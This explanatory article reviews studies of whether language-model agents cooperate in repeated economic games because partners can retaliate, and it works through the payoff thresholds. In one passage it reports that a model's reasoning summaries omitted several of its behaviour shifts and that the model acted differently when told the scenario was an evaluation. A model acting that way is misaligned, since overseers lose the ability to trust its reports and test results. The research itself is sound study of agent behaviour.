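# Does AI agents' cooperation depend on their opponents' ability to retaliate?

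## What is being tested, and what self-interest predicts

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained to continue text. Agents negotiate prices, draw on shared resources and divide up work, both with people and with one another. Researchers study these interactions in small games in which the players earn points. In many of these games the agents cooperate, meaning they pass up a gain that would cause their partner a larger loss.

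An agent may cooperate because a cheated partner would lower its payoff in later rounds, or for a reason that would still hold if the partner had no way to respond. As long as the partner can retaliate, an observer who sees only their moves cannot tell which kind of agent it is. To find out, an experimenter has to change the partner's retaliation capacity, which is how much the partner can lower an agent's payoff in response to what the agent did. Cooperation that stops when the partner loses this capacity, with nothing else changed, is retaliation-dependent. Cooperation that continues when the partner can neither punish nor repay is unconditional.

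Two older models illustrate the difference. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered Google's gemini-2.5-flash and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. After each round, the match had a fixed probability of ending, which the players knew. When that probability was 10%, gemini-2.5-flash cooperated in 85% of its moves and gpt-4o-mini in 88%. At 25%, the rates were 77% and 87%. At 75%, where three in four matches end before the partner can respond to the first move, gemini-2.5-flash cooperated 2% of the time and gpt-4o-mini 96%.

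The threat effect is the cooperation rate when the partner can retaliate minus the rate when it cannot. Using the 10% tournament for the first rate and the 75% tournament for the second gives an effect of about 83 percentage points for gemini-2.5-flash and minus 8 for gpt-4o-mini. These figures are rough because partners in the 75% tournament still had some chance to retaliate, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The mix of opponents also changed between phases, as high-scoring players multiplied and low-scoring ones dropped out. In the 75% tournament, gemini-2.5-flash grew from 2 of the 24 players to 17 by the fourth phase, while gpt-4o-mini made only 194 moves and was eliminated after the second. Still, the two models started in the same population with identically worded instructions, and a gap of 94 points is hard to attribute to their opponents.

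### How a language model plays a game

Experimenters describe the game to a language model in a written message. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of six models in four games, uses typical prompts. The model is told that it is playing with another player and should maximize its total points. The message lists two actions, neutrally labeled A0 and A1, and the points each player gets for each combination. If the game repeats, the message also explains that the same partner will see the chosen action in later rounds and that another round follows with a probability of 80%, and it lists what both players did in the last three rounds. The model then assigns a percentage to each action. A program picks an action at random according to those percentages, calculates the points, adds the result to the history and sends the next message.

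Payne and Alloui-Cros used a similar loop, giving players a history of up to twenty moves and asking for some reasoning followed by the letter C or D. The players had no memory beyond that history. In such a set-up, an agent learns of its partner's power to retaliate only from the text, either as a stated rule or as a pattern in past moves. The experimenter can therefore vary that power by changing only one sentence. But an agent may also miss a threat because it misread that sentence.

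The stated goal also matters. Both of these studies told the models to maximize their own score, so they measured how a model plays when someone has asked it to be selfish. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, gave no such instruction. In their simulated environment, a model earns credits, pays 10 of them per round for its own upkeep, and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. They also tell the model that there is no correct answer. They point out that nobody can pay a model the way a laboratory pays human subjects, and that it is unclear what models want. Every experiment of this kind therefore relies on the model's willingness to treat points or credits as if they mattered. The models they tested did consistently prefer more credits to fewer, other things equal, which is all the arithmetic below requires.

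### The prisoner's dilemma and the price of defecting

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this type at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners and the name. Payne and Alloui-Cros used the classic payoffs, with the agent's points first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
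| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a conventional letter. T, the temptation, is the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator. R, the reward, is the 3 points each player gets when both cooperate. P, the punishment, is the 1 point each gets when both defect, whether or not either meant to punish the other. S, the sucker's payoff, is the 0 points for cooperating with a defector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so the agent does not need to predict the partner's choice or know the partner's payoffs. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each.

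That argument settles what a self-interested player does in a one-shot game, where the players never meet again. Repetition changes the answer because the partner can base its later moves on the agent's earlier ones. Two simple strategies do this. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so it answers each defection with one of its own and resumes cooperating after the other player does. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but after a single defection by the other player it defects for the rest of the match.

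Suppose the partner plays grim trigger and each round is followed by another with probability δ, the continuation probability. (An ending chance of 10% is a δ of 0.9.) An agent that always cooperates gets R now, R with probability δ in the next round, R with probability δ² in the one after, and so on:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ)

An agent that defects now gets T once. After that the partner retaliates, and the agent's payoff in every later round is lower than R by some amount h, the harm that the partner can inflict per round:

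T + δ(R−h)/(1−δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) and collecting terms leaves δh ≥ (1−δ)(T−R), which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−R+h)

Defecting gains the agent T−R once and loses it h in each later round, and the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1−δ). With the payoffs above, the gain is 2. Under grim trigger, a defector's payoff falls from 3 points a round to 1, so h is also 2 and the threshold for δ is 2/(2+2) = 0.5.

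The experimenter can weaken the partner's retaliation by raising the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2.5. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since 5 > 3 > 2.5 > 0, but retaliation now takes only half a point per round from the agent. The threshold for δ rises to 2/(2+0.5) = 0.8. If both games have the same 25% chance of ending each round, so that δ is 0.75, a self-interested agent should cooperate with a partner that can take 2 points a round from it and defect against one that can take only half a point.

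With h = 0 the threshold is 2/2 = 1. A match that might end has a δ below 1, so cooperating never earns the agent more than defecting. The temptation to defect is even stronger in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma if the partner cooperates whatever happens, because the agent can then take 5 points in every round, gaining 2 each time rather than once.

The threshold also depends on how the partner retaliates. Against tit-for-tat, an agent can defect once and then restore cooperation. It earns 5 points when it defects, 0 in the next round when it cooperates and the partner retaliates, and 3 per round after that. Compared with steady cooperation, it gains 2 points now and loses 3 one round later, so defecting is not worthwhile only if 3δ ≥ 2. With these payoffs, a self-interested player therefore needs a δ of at least 2/3 to keep cooperating with tit-for-tat, compared with 1/2 for the less forgiving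 strategy.

The three tournaments had a δ of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. The first two values are above both thresholds and the third is below both, so self-interest predicts substantial cooperation in the first two tournaments and a collapse in the third, which is how gemini-2.5-flash played. It does not predict 100% cooperation in any of them, because one opponent moved at random, and defecting always scores more against a random player. For gpt-4o-mini at a δ of 0.25, the prediction fails whatever we assume about how a cooperating partner would respond to defection. The expected number of later rounds is one third, and an agent can lose at most 5 points in a round, so the worst possible retaliation is an expected loss of about 1.7 points, less than the 2 points gained by defecting against a cooperator.

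When δ is high, a self-interested agent can sensibly cooperate, but it can also sensibly defect. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that, if δ is high enough, rational players in a repeated game can sustain any combination of moves that is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game (an outcome in which nobody gains by changing their own move alone). Their proof uses threats in the style of grim trigger. But they also note that permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by cooperating if it expects its partner to defect whatever happens. So an agent that defects above the threshold may still have taken retaliation into account, and one that cooperates there may be purely self-interested. Cooperation below the threshold is more informative, because a self-interested agent that calculated correctly would defect.

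A known ending removes the threat of retaliation altogether. If both players know that round ten is the last, neither can retaliate for a defection in that round, so a self-interested player defects as it would in a one-shot game. Each player can foresee that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Players who do not reason that far back often cooperate until the last round and defect only then, a pattern called final-round defection.

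### Three motives behind the same move

People describe cooperative agents as wary of reprisals, as fair-minded or as kind, often without distinguishing between these. Each description predicts something different.

An agent that is trying to avoid retaliation chooses its moves by the arithmetic above. It acts to increase its own points, and takes its partner into account only because the partner's later moves can raise or lower them.

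Reciprocity means answering a partner's past cooperation with cooperation and its past defection with defection. A reciprocating agent repays cooperation even when the partner will never have another chance to move. *SODE* (2026) measures reciprocity as the agent's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones, whose strategies aim to exploit the other player. A score near zero means that the agent treats both kinds of partner alike, either cooperating with everyone or defecting against everyone. A high score does not establish that the agent is motivated by reciprocity, because a self-interested agent also has good reason to treat the two kinds differently. For example, gemini-2.5-flash looked like a strict reciprocator in the 10% tournament, where it cooperated 99% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation and 3% of the time after being exploited. In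 the 75% tournament it never cooperated after either outcome, so the earlier pattern depended on the prospect of future rounds.

An agent that cares about its partner counts the partner's payoff as part of its own goal. Suppose it values each of its own points at 1 and each of its partner's points at v. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3v to the agent and defecting is worth 5, so it cooperates if v is at least 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5v and defecting is worth 1 + v, so a v of 1/4 is enough. An agent with v above 2/3 therefore cooperates whatever the partner does, even if the partner can't retaliate.

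The table gives the prediction for each motive in a prisoner's dilemma. The non-retaliating partner cooperates in every round, and the agent knows this.

| Motive | One-shot game | Known last round, after steady cooperation | Partner that never retaliates | Partner with little power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates only if δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−R+h), so rarely when h is small |
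| Reciprocity | No prediction, as there is no past move to answer | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates if the partner has cooperated |
| Care for the partner (v above 2/3) | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

An agent that cooperates in a known last round is not acting out of fear of retaliation, but it could be repaying the partner or caring about it. To tell these two motives apart, the experimenter needs a partner that has just defected and has no further move. A reciprocating agent defects against this partner, while a caring agent still cooperates. In other games, the partner can never retaliate. In the dictator game, for example, one player divides a sum and the other can only accept. Agents may also have mixed motives, such as a modest concern for the partner that leads them to cooperate only when retaliation is also possible.

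Perrault and Wilder base their experiments on a similar division. In their scheme, an action can benefit an agent directly, benefit it instrumentally (through later repayment, for instance), or benefit another agent whose welfare it values for its own sake. One of their designs keeps the description of the partner fixed and changes only whether anyone will learn what the agent did. If the agent's concern for the partner depends on who the partner is, it should be the same in both conditions, and any change in behaviour must come from instrumental motives.

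They applied this in October 2026 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In the baseline condition, the partner never learned of the decision, so it could not punish or repay it. Fable 5.1 valued a credit for nearly any partner as highly as a credit for itself, and it let its own instance shut down so that the partner could continue. Telling it that future partners would see its record changed little. GPT-5.6 Sol gave equal weight only to partners that the prompt described as its own continuation, as a fork of itself or as having similar goals. It became more generous with credits when its actions were public, but no more willing to shut itself down. GLM 5.3 resembled Sol. In these experiments, most of Fable 5.1's cooperation was unconditional, while part of Sol's depended on whether its actions were public. The public condition tests the effect of reputation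 among future partners, which is broader than retaliation by the current partner.

Perrault and Wilder warn against inferring from these results that the models have fixed characters, since changes in framing can alter their behaviour dramatically. Sol gave up far less for its partners, even those it had previously favoured, when the prompt described the scenario as an evaluation that would be repeated many times and scored on average credits.

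Unconditional cooperation is not proof of care either. An agent may help a powerless partner because the two share a goal. Perrault and Wilder note that such help should stop once their interests diverge, while an agent that values its partner or group for its own sake should keep helping. An agent may also have miscalculated. At a 75% chance of ending, gpt-4o-mini wrote that cooperating might build trust and lead to more cooperative rounds. That reason is self-interested, but mistaken at those odds. In the one coded case from that tournament where gemini-2.5-flash mentioned the match's length and still cooperated, it had calculated an expected length of four rounds instead of 1.33. Four rounds would correspond to a δ of 0.75, at which cooperating is in the agent's own interest.

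Models' stated reasons are useful but limited evidence of why they cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the written reasoning of their players with up to fifteen kinds of justification, including self-interest, influence over the partner's later moves, reciprocity and the welfare of all players. Self-interest and equilibrium reasoning were the most common grounds for cooperating. Reciprocity appeared occasionally in repeated play, mostly from Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results fit the players' instructions to maximize their own points, and are little evidence of what the players would do without those instructions. Written reasons can also omit what influenced the agent. Perrault and Wilder found that the reasoning summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol understated or almost entirely omitted several of its shifts in behaviour. Behaviour under changed conditions is better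 evidence, and the stated reasons can be used to check it.

### When one side has more power

So far the two players have been equals. A power asymmetry is a difference between players in what they can take, block or inflict. The threshold formula suggests that the stronger player needs a longer future to make cooperation worthwhile, because it has less to lose from its partner's retaliation. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) models this effect in whole populations using evolutionary game theory, in which higher-earning strategies spread and lower-earning ones die out.

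They began with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a benefit. A high-power player gives (1+α)b and a low-power player gives (1−α)b, where α runs from 0 for equals towards 1 for extreme asymmetry. The total benefit of mutual cooperation stays at 2b, so only its distribution changes. Players either reciprocate by tit-for-tat or always defect. When power is a permanent trait, mutual cooperation between strong and weak is stable only if the continuation probability exceeds

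c/((1−α)b)

This is the earlier threshold in different notation. The strong player saves the cost c by defecting, so T−R = c. If the weak partner then stops cooperating, the strong player loses its net gain from the relationship, so h = (1−α)b − c. Adding T−R and h gives (1−α)b.

With b = 1 and c = 0.4, values that Colnaghi and colleagues use in several of their examples, cooperation between equals needs a continuation probability above 0.4. At α = 0.5 the strong player needs more than 0.8, and at α = 0.6 the threshold reaches 1, which is impossible to exceed. The weak player's threshold falls to about 0.27 at α = 0.5, because it receives more from cooperation and so has more to lose. As α rises, the strong player is therefore the first to lose its incentive to cooperate. Colnaghi and colleagues cite experiments with people that are consistent with this. Cooperation is less common in unequal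 prisoner's dilemmas, and the players who gain least from it are the most tempted to defect.

They then let power vary, so that an individual could be the stronger party in one encounter and the weaker in the next, and allowed strategies that treat equals, stronger partners and weaker partners differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, treating them differently was rarely an advantage. The successful strategies either reciprocated with everyone or defected against everyone, and reciprocity won only when the probability of another round was high enough.

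The results were different in the snowdrift game, in which two people are stuck behind a snowdrift and both get home if at least one shovels. Each would like the other to do all the work, but in the standard version shovelling alone is still better than staying stuck, so a player facing a defector does best to cooperate. When the continuation probability was low, a strategy of cooperating with equal or stronger partners and defecting against weaker ones did well. As the continuation probability rose, reciprocating with everyone became more successful than that strategy. In both games, average cooperation fell as power became more unequal, and it fell further when the continuation probability was high.

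How far this applies to AI agents depends on three features of the model. First, its players care only about their own payoffs and don't value their partners, so the result describes how cooperation that depends on retaliation fares under inequality. It doesn't apply to an agent like Fable 5.1 in the baseline condition above. Second, power in the model is the ability to give more or less, and other kinds of power may work differently. Colnaghi and colleagues cite experiments in which unequal power to punish raised cooperation when players could choose how much to contribute, but not when they could only cooperate or defect. Third, exploiting the weak succeeds in the snowdrift game partly because everyone takes turns being weak, so a player who shovels for a stronger partner one day has a weaker partner shovel for them another day. An AI agent that is always the stronger party is closer to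 the model with permanent power, where the formula sets no limit on how badly a self-interested agent treats a partner with little to offer or withhold.

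## Varying whether the game has a future

A partner can retaliate only if it moves again after the agent defects. Researchers can therefore limit retaliation without changing the payoffs in any round. They have done this by letting the players meet only once, announcing which round is the last, lowering the continuation probability δ, or giving the agent a new partner in every round.

Each method changes something besides retaliation. One-shot play removes the past as well as the future, so an agent that likes to repay its partners has no earlier moves to respond to. An announced last round keeps the history of play, but the agent has to notice which round it is in. Lowering δ changes one number in the prompt, and a self-interested agent has a clear reason to react only if the change crosses the threshold, (T−R)/(T−R+h). With new partners, the cheated partner can no longer retaliate, but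 later partners may if they can see the agent's record.

The newest models in the experiments below are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Perrault and Wilder's October 2026 experiments used newer models, but they varied who would learn of a decision rather than the number of rounds.

### Playing once

Tewolde and colleagues had language models play the same four games both once and repeatedly. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. They ran every match-up three times, which came to more than 50,000 decisions.

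One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2 and the other earns the lower price minus $2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put another $4 into a business that quadruples its funds, and the owner decides whether to share the proceeds.

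The prompt for the repeated games gave an 80% chance of another round, but every match ran for fifteen rounds. Tewolde and colleagues weighted each round by the chance that it would have taken place. This removes the effect of random differences in match length while keeping the incentives described in the prompt.

They scaled the average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The table shows this measure for each game. It also gives the δ above which a self-interested player can sensibly cooperate, assuming that partners respond to a single defection by defecting forever. The last two columns cover the experiments with changing partners, discussed at the end of this section.

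| Game | Threshold for δ | Played once | Same partner, δ = 0.8 | New partners, record visible | New partners, longer record visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust (for the owner) | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

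In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. Each cooperative move therefore adds 1 point to the joint total, so the scaled payoff equals the cooperation rate. The models cooperated in about 10% of one-shot moves and 77% of repeated ones, a threat effect of 67 percentage points. Most of the one-shot cooperation came from GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time. The newer models usually defected in every one-shot game, whether or not they reasoned before answering.

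Fear of retaliation could explain this gap, but so could reciprocity, because only the repeated game gives the agent past cooperation to repay.

The differences between games are a reason to interpret the repeated rounds carefully too. An agent that fails to see that a threat makes cooperation worthwhile will show a small threat effect, and an experimenter who looks only at that number could mistake it for indifference to retaliation. All four thresholds lie below 0.8, so cooperation could have been worthwhile in every game. The traveler's dilemma has the lowest threshold, because undercutting gains a seller $1 once and can cost it $3 in every later round. Yet the models got only about a third of the way to full cooperation there, compared with nearly 90% in the trust game, where the threshold is highest. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often undercut their partner or kept their points in the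 first round, before anyone had given them a reason to.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replace lower-scoring ones. The average for repeated play rose from 0.59 to 0.99, while the one-shot average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. These figures suggest that users who keep switching to whichever agent earns most would end up with agents that cooperate almost perfectly in repeated games but almost never in one-shot games.

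### Announcing the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave the rules, the full history of play, the total number of rounds and the current round. Two letters, drawn at random for each match, stood for the options.

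The sixteen models in the first part of the study, mostly cheaper ones, played both one another and simple scripts such as tit-for-tat. Nine more capable models played only the scripts, with one trial for each combination of script and game. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in ten-round matches.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
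| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Rounds 9 and 10 make a good comparison because the agent faces the same partner in the same game with almost the same history. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating altogether in round 10. Defecting only in the last round is the most profitable strategy against a partner that plays tit-for-tat. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns 32 points, compared with 30 for either cooperating throughout or defecting from round 9 onward, and 14 for defecting throughout. The model's written reasoning often mentioned trust and reputation up to round 9, then turned to strategy and defection in round 10. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's late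 cooperation was therefore retaliation-dependent, and so was GPT-4.1's.

GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 both changed by about a point between the two rounds, but for opposite reasons. GPT-5 Nano had no cooperation to withdraw. Interpreting a threat effect near zero therefore requires knowing the starting cooperation rate.

According to Affonso, human players typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in an announced last round, so 57% is high. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, and points to the model's last-round reasoning about fairness and mutual benefit. But Affonso also says the model may simply not be inclined to reason backward from the last round.

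The rate itself can have a more modest explanation. It corresponds to 41 of 72 matches, which leaves a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45 to 68%, and the partners in those matches were scripts, some of which defect in every round or at random. Over the whole match, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. Suppose that 59% of the scripts cooperated in round 9. An agent that merely kept up its usual habit in round 10 would then cooperate at a rate of

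0.59 × 92.8% + 0.41 × 4.5% ≈ 57%

which is the observed figure. No special attachment to cooperation in the last round is needed to produce it.

This is an inference because the 59% is assumed. Opus 4.6's cooperation fell from 79% in round 5 to 56% in round 9, and if it was following its usual habit in round 9, about 58% of its partners must have cooperated in round 8. A similar figure one round later is plausible. But Affonso's summary tables only give the scripts' average for rounds 1 to 9, which was 72%. If that share also cooperated in round 9, habit would have produced 68% cooperation in round 10, and the observed 57% would include a moderate drop at the end. Affonso has put the individual choices online, and the share of scripts that cooperated in round 9 would settle the question. Splitting Opus's last-round moves by the partner's previous move would be even more useful, because it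 would separate reciprocity from care.

By the same arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably did respond to the lack of a future, though less completely than Gemini 3 Pro. Its usual habits would produce its last-round cooperation rate of 32% only if its partners' cooperation had dropped to about 29% in round 9. Its own behaviour in round 9 implies that its partners cooperated about 65% of the time in round 8, and the scripted partners are unlikely to have changed that much in one round.

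Fear of retaliation cannot explain the 57% unless Opus 4.6 overlooked that the game was ending. Reciprocity can explain it, but reciprocity is narrower than lastingly valuing cooperation for its own sake. Opus 4.6 would probably keep cooperating with a partner that had lost its power to retaliate as long as that partner had cooperated, but would probably cooperate little if the partner had defected.

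Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both this study and the previous one. It almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, where it was instructed to maximize its points, but it cooperated about a third of the time in the last rounds of Affonso's games. The partner could not respond in either case. However, the instructions differed, and only in Affonso's games did the model have nine earlier rounds to act on, so the two rates cannot both measure its willingness to cooperate when no more rounds follow.

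### Lowering the chance of another round

Unlike announcing when the game will end, lowering δ can weaken the threat of retaliation gradually, and it leaves no final round from which a player can reason backward. But the experimenter has to take the payoffs into account when choosing values of δ. The table compares three studies of the prisoner's dilemma and gives two thresholds for δ, one for a partner that never forgives a defection and one for a partner that plays tit-for-tat.

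| Study | Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Threshold, unforgiving partner | Threshold, tit-for-tat | Values of δ below both | Values of δ above both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.75, 0.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 100, 65, 35, 10 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0, 0.5 | 0.75 |

Tewolde and colleagues varied δ from 0.7 to 0.9 and concluded that it had little effect on cooperation in the repeated game. The models cooperated about 86% of the time at 0.7 and 77% at 0.8. They add that Pal, Mallela and colleagues found the same in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (2026).

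Every value of δ that Tewolde and colleagues tried lies well above the threshold of 0.5, so their results don't show that the models ignore the future. Their prompts displayed only the last three rounds, but even if retaliation lasted just that long, the threshold would rise only to about 0.54. A self-interested player that calculates perfectly has no reason to stop cooperating with a retaliating partner when δ falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Most of the same models did stop cooperating when the game had no second round, so they must change their behaviour at some δ between 0 and 0.7. To find out where, an experimenter would have to test values around 0.5.

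Of the three studies, only Payne and Alloui-Cros tested both values of δ well above the thresholds and a low but positive value. When they lowered δ from 0.75 to 0.25, gemini-2.5-flash almost stopped cooperating, while gpt-4o-mini continued to cooperate. They tested an older pair of models only at 0.9 and 0.75. Between those values, gemini-1.5-flash's cooperation rate fell from 63% to 47%, while gpt-3.5-turbo's stayed at about 80%. The older Gemini model therefore became less cooperative while δ was still above both thresholds. That can still be self-interested, because the tournament included players that moved at random or alternated between cooperating and defecting, and a shorter match gives an agent less time to recover what it loses by cooperating with one of them.

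Small differences like these are hard to interpret because the mix of opponents also affects cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran three tournaments with gemini-2.5-flash at a δ of 0.9. The model cooperated 85% of the time in the standard field, 84% when they put a random player back into the population in every phase, and 93% when most of its opponents were language models or copies of itself. The 8-point difference between the first and last of these, with no change in δ, is as large as the model's drop between δ values of 0.9 and 0.75. Its drop at a δ of 0.25 is far larger.

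*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) takes its design from an experiment with people that Pedro Dal Bó published in 2005. The design pairs each value of δ with an announced number of rounds equal to the average match length at that δ. A δ of 0.5 is paired with two rounds and a δ of 0.75 with four. A δ of 0 is paired with one round, and these two descriptions define exactly the same game. Models from 2024 and early 2025 played both versions in each pair. Opponents rotated so that no two players met in more than one match, which prevented a player from retaliating in one match for what an opponent had done in another.

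The table shows the cooperation rates at the two extremes.

| Player | One round announced | δ = 0 | Four rounds announced | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10.3% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 21.1% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100% | 30.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0% | 62.5% | 40.6% | 65.9% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
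| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

People treated the two descriptions of a one-round game alike, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5% of games when the prompt announced a single round and in all of them when it gave a continuation probability (δ) of zero. Zheng and colleagues attribute this difference to wording that evokes a future, which seems to bring out cooperative habits even when the stated probability rules a future out. The order of play may also have contributed, because each session went through all three values of δ in ascending or descending order, so the games with a δ of 0 came just before or after games that could continue.

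The estimated threat effect depends on the method used to vary the future. For GPT-4o, moving from one announced round to four raised cooperation by 25 points, while moving from a δ of 0 to 0.75 raised it by only 5. In people, the effects were 11 points for announced rounds and 28 for δ. An experimenter who used only announced rounds could therefore conclude that GPT-4o is more responsive to the future than people are, while one who used only δ could conclude the opposite.

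Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated almost constantly in the δ sessions, but this cooperation was conditional, since most of it ended when the talk of continuation was removed and a single round was announced. The samples are also small. The one-round percentages are all close to multiples of 1/32, which suggests 32 decisions per model, so DeepSeek-V3's 12.5% and 3.1% would correspond to four cooperative moves and one, respectively.

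The two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly cooperated under any description. A δ of 0.75 is above both thresholds, and two players who cooperated throughout would have earned 65 points a round instead of 35. But these models may have expected their partners to defect, in which case defecting was sensible. The experiment doesn't show whether the threat of retaliation would matter to them once they had begun to cooperate. Testing that would require partners that cooperate for the first several rounds.

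Humans also responded to δ before it reached the threshold of 0.54. They cooperated 27% of the time when δ was 0.5, compared with 10% in games of two announced rounds. The six models' pooled rate was 38% when δ was 0.5 and 21% in the two-round games. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 increased human cooperation to 38% but left the models' pooled rate unchanged, although self-interest predicts a change when δ crosses the threshold. The pooled rates hide large differences between models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated about 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 1%.

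### Changing partners every round

Changing the agent's partner every round keeps the game going but separates the agent from any player it has cheated. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports that this had a large effect on people but little of the expected effect on small models. The human data come from an earlier experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022), in which participants played a hundred rounds. They cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. The fall of about 28 points happens to match the human response to δ in Dal Bó's data.

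Gao and Raffo tested five open models small enough to run locally, using the same payoffs. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, with both fixed and changing partners. Gemma 7B's cooperation fell from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones, the largest fall among the models, and Falcon 7B's stayed above 87%. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated somewhat more when its partners changed, and Phi Mini MoE's cooperation rose from 28% to 50%.

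The results suggest that these models barely respond to the threat of retaliation, or respond in the wrong direction, but the design leaves other explanations open. With a fixed partner, the prompt listed all the previous rounds. With changing partners, it told the agent that its opponent would change and left out the history of play with that opponent, who had no memory either. This removed the record of past defections as well as the threat of retaliation, which may explain why Phi cooperated more with changing partners. If Phi spent much of the fixed-partner match answering defections it could see in the history, removing the history would have made it more cooperative whether or not it understood that retaliation had become impossible.

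Qwen's perfect record could reflect either unconditional cooperation or a preference for the first option or the letter B. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and the cooperative option was always B, for blue, and always listed first. Affonso guards against this by randomizing the letters. Gao and Raffo also told the models to maximize their points while describing each as a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, which could weaken any response to incentives. They leave repeated independent runs and other prompts to future work.

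Tewolde and colleagues changed players' partners but kept a record of what each player did. In one version, players saw what their current partner had done in its last three rounds. In the other, they also saw what that partner's earlier opponents had done, and those opponents' opponents in turn. Players need this longer record to tell whether a partner was cheating or punishing a known cheat, which should not hurt its reputation.

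A visible record still allows retaliation, but by strangers. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, with the full record and a high enough δ, this can in theory support as much cooperation as a fixed partner. In practice, the average payoff fell from 0.59 with a fixed partner to 0.32 with the short record, and the long record lowered it further, to 0.23.

How the models treated one another partly explains this. They punished defectors, defecting 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A self-interested agent's incentive to cooperate depends on how much better others treat it after it cooperates than after it defects. If a record of cooperation brings little benefit, h is small, and defecting can be the better choice even if nearly everyone punishes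 defectors.

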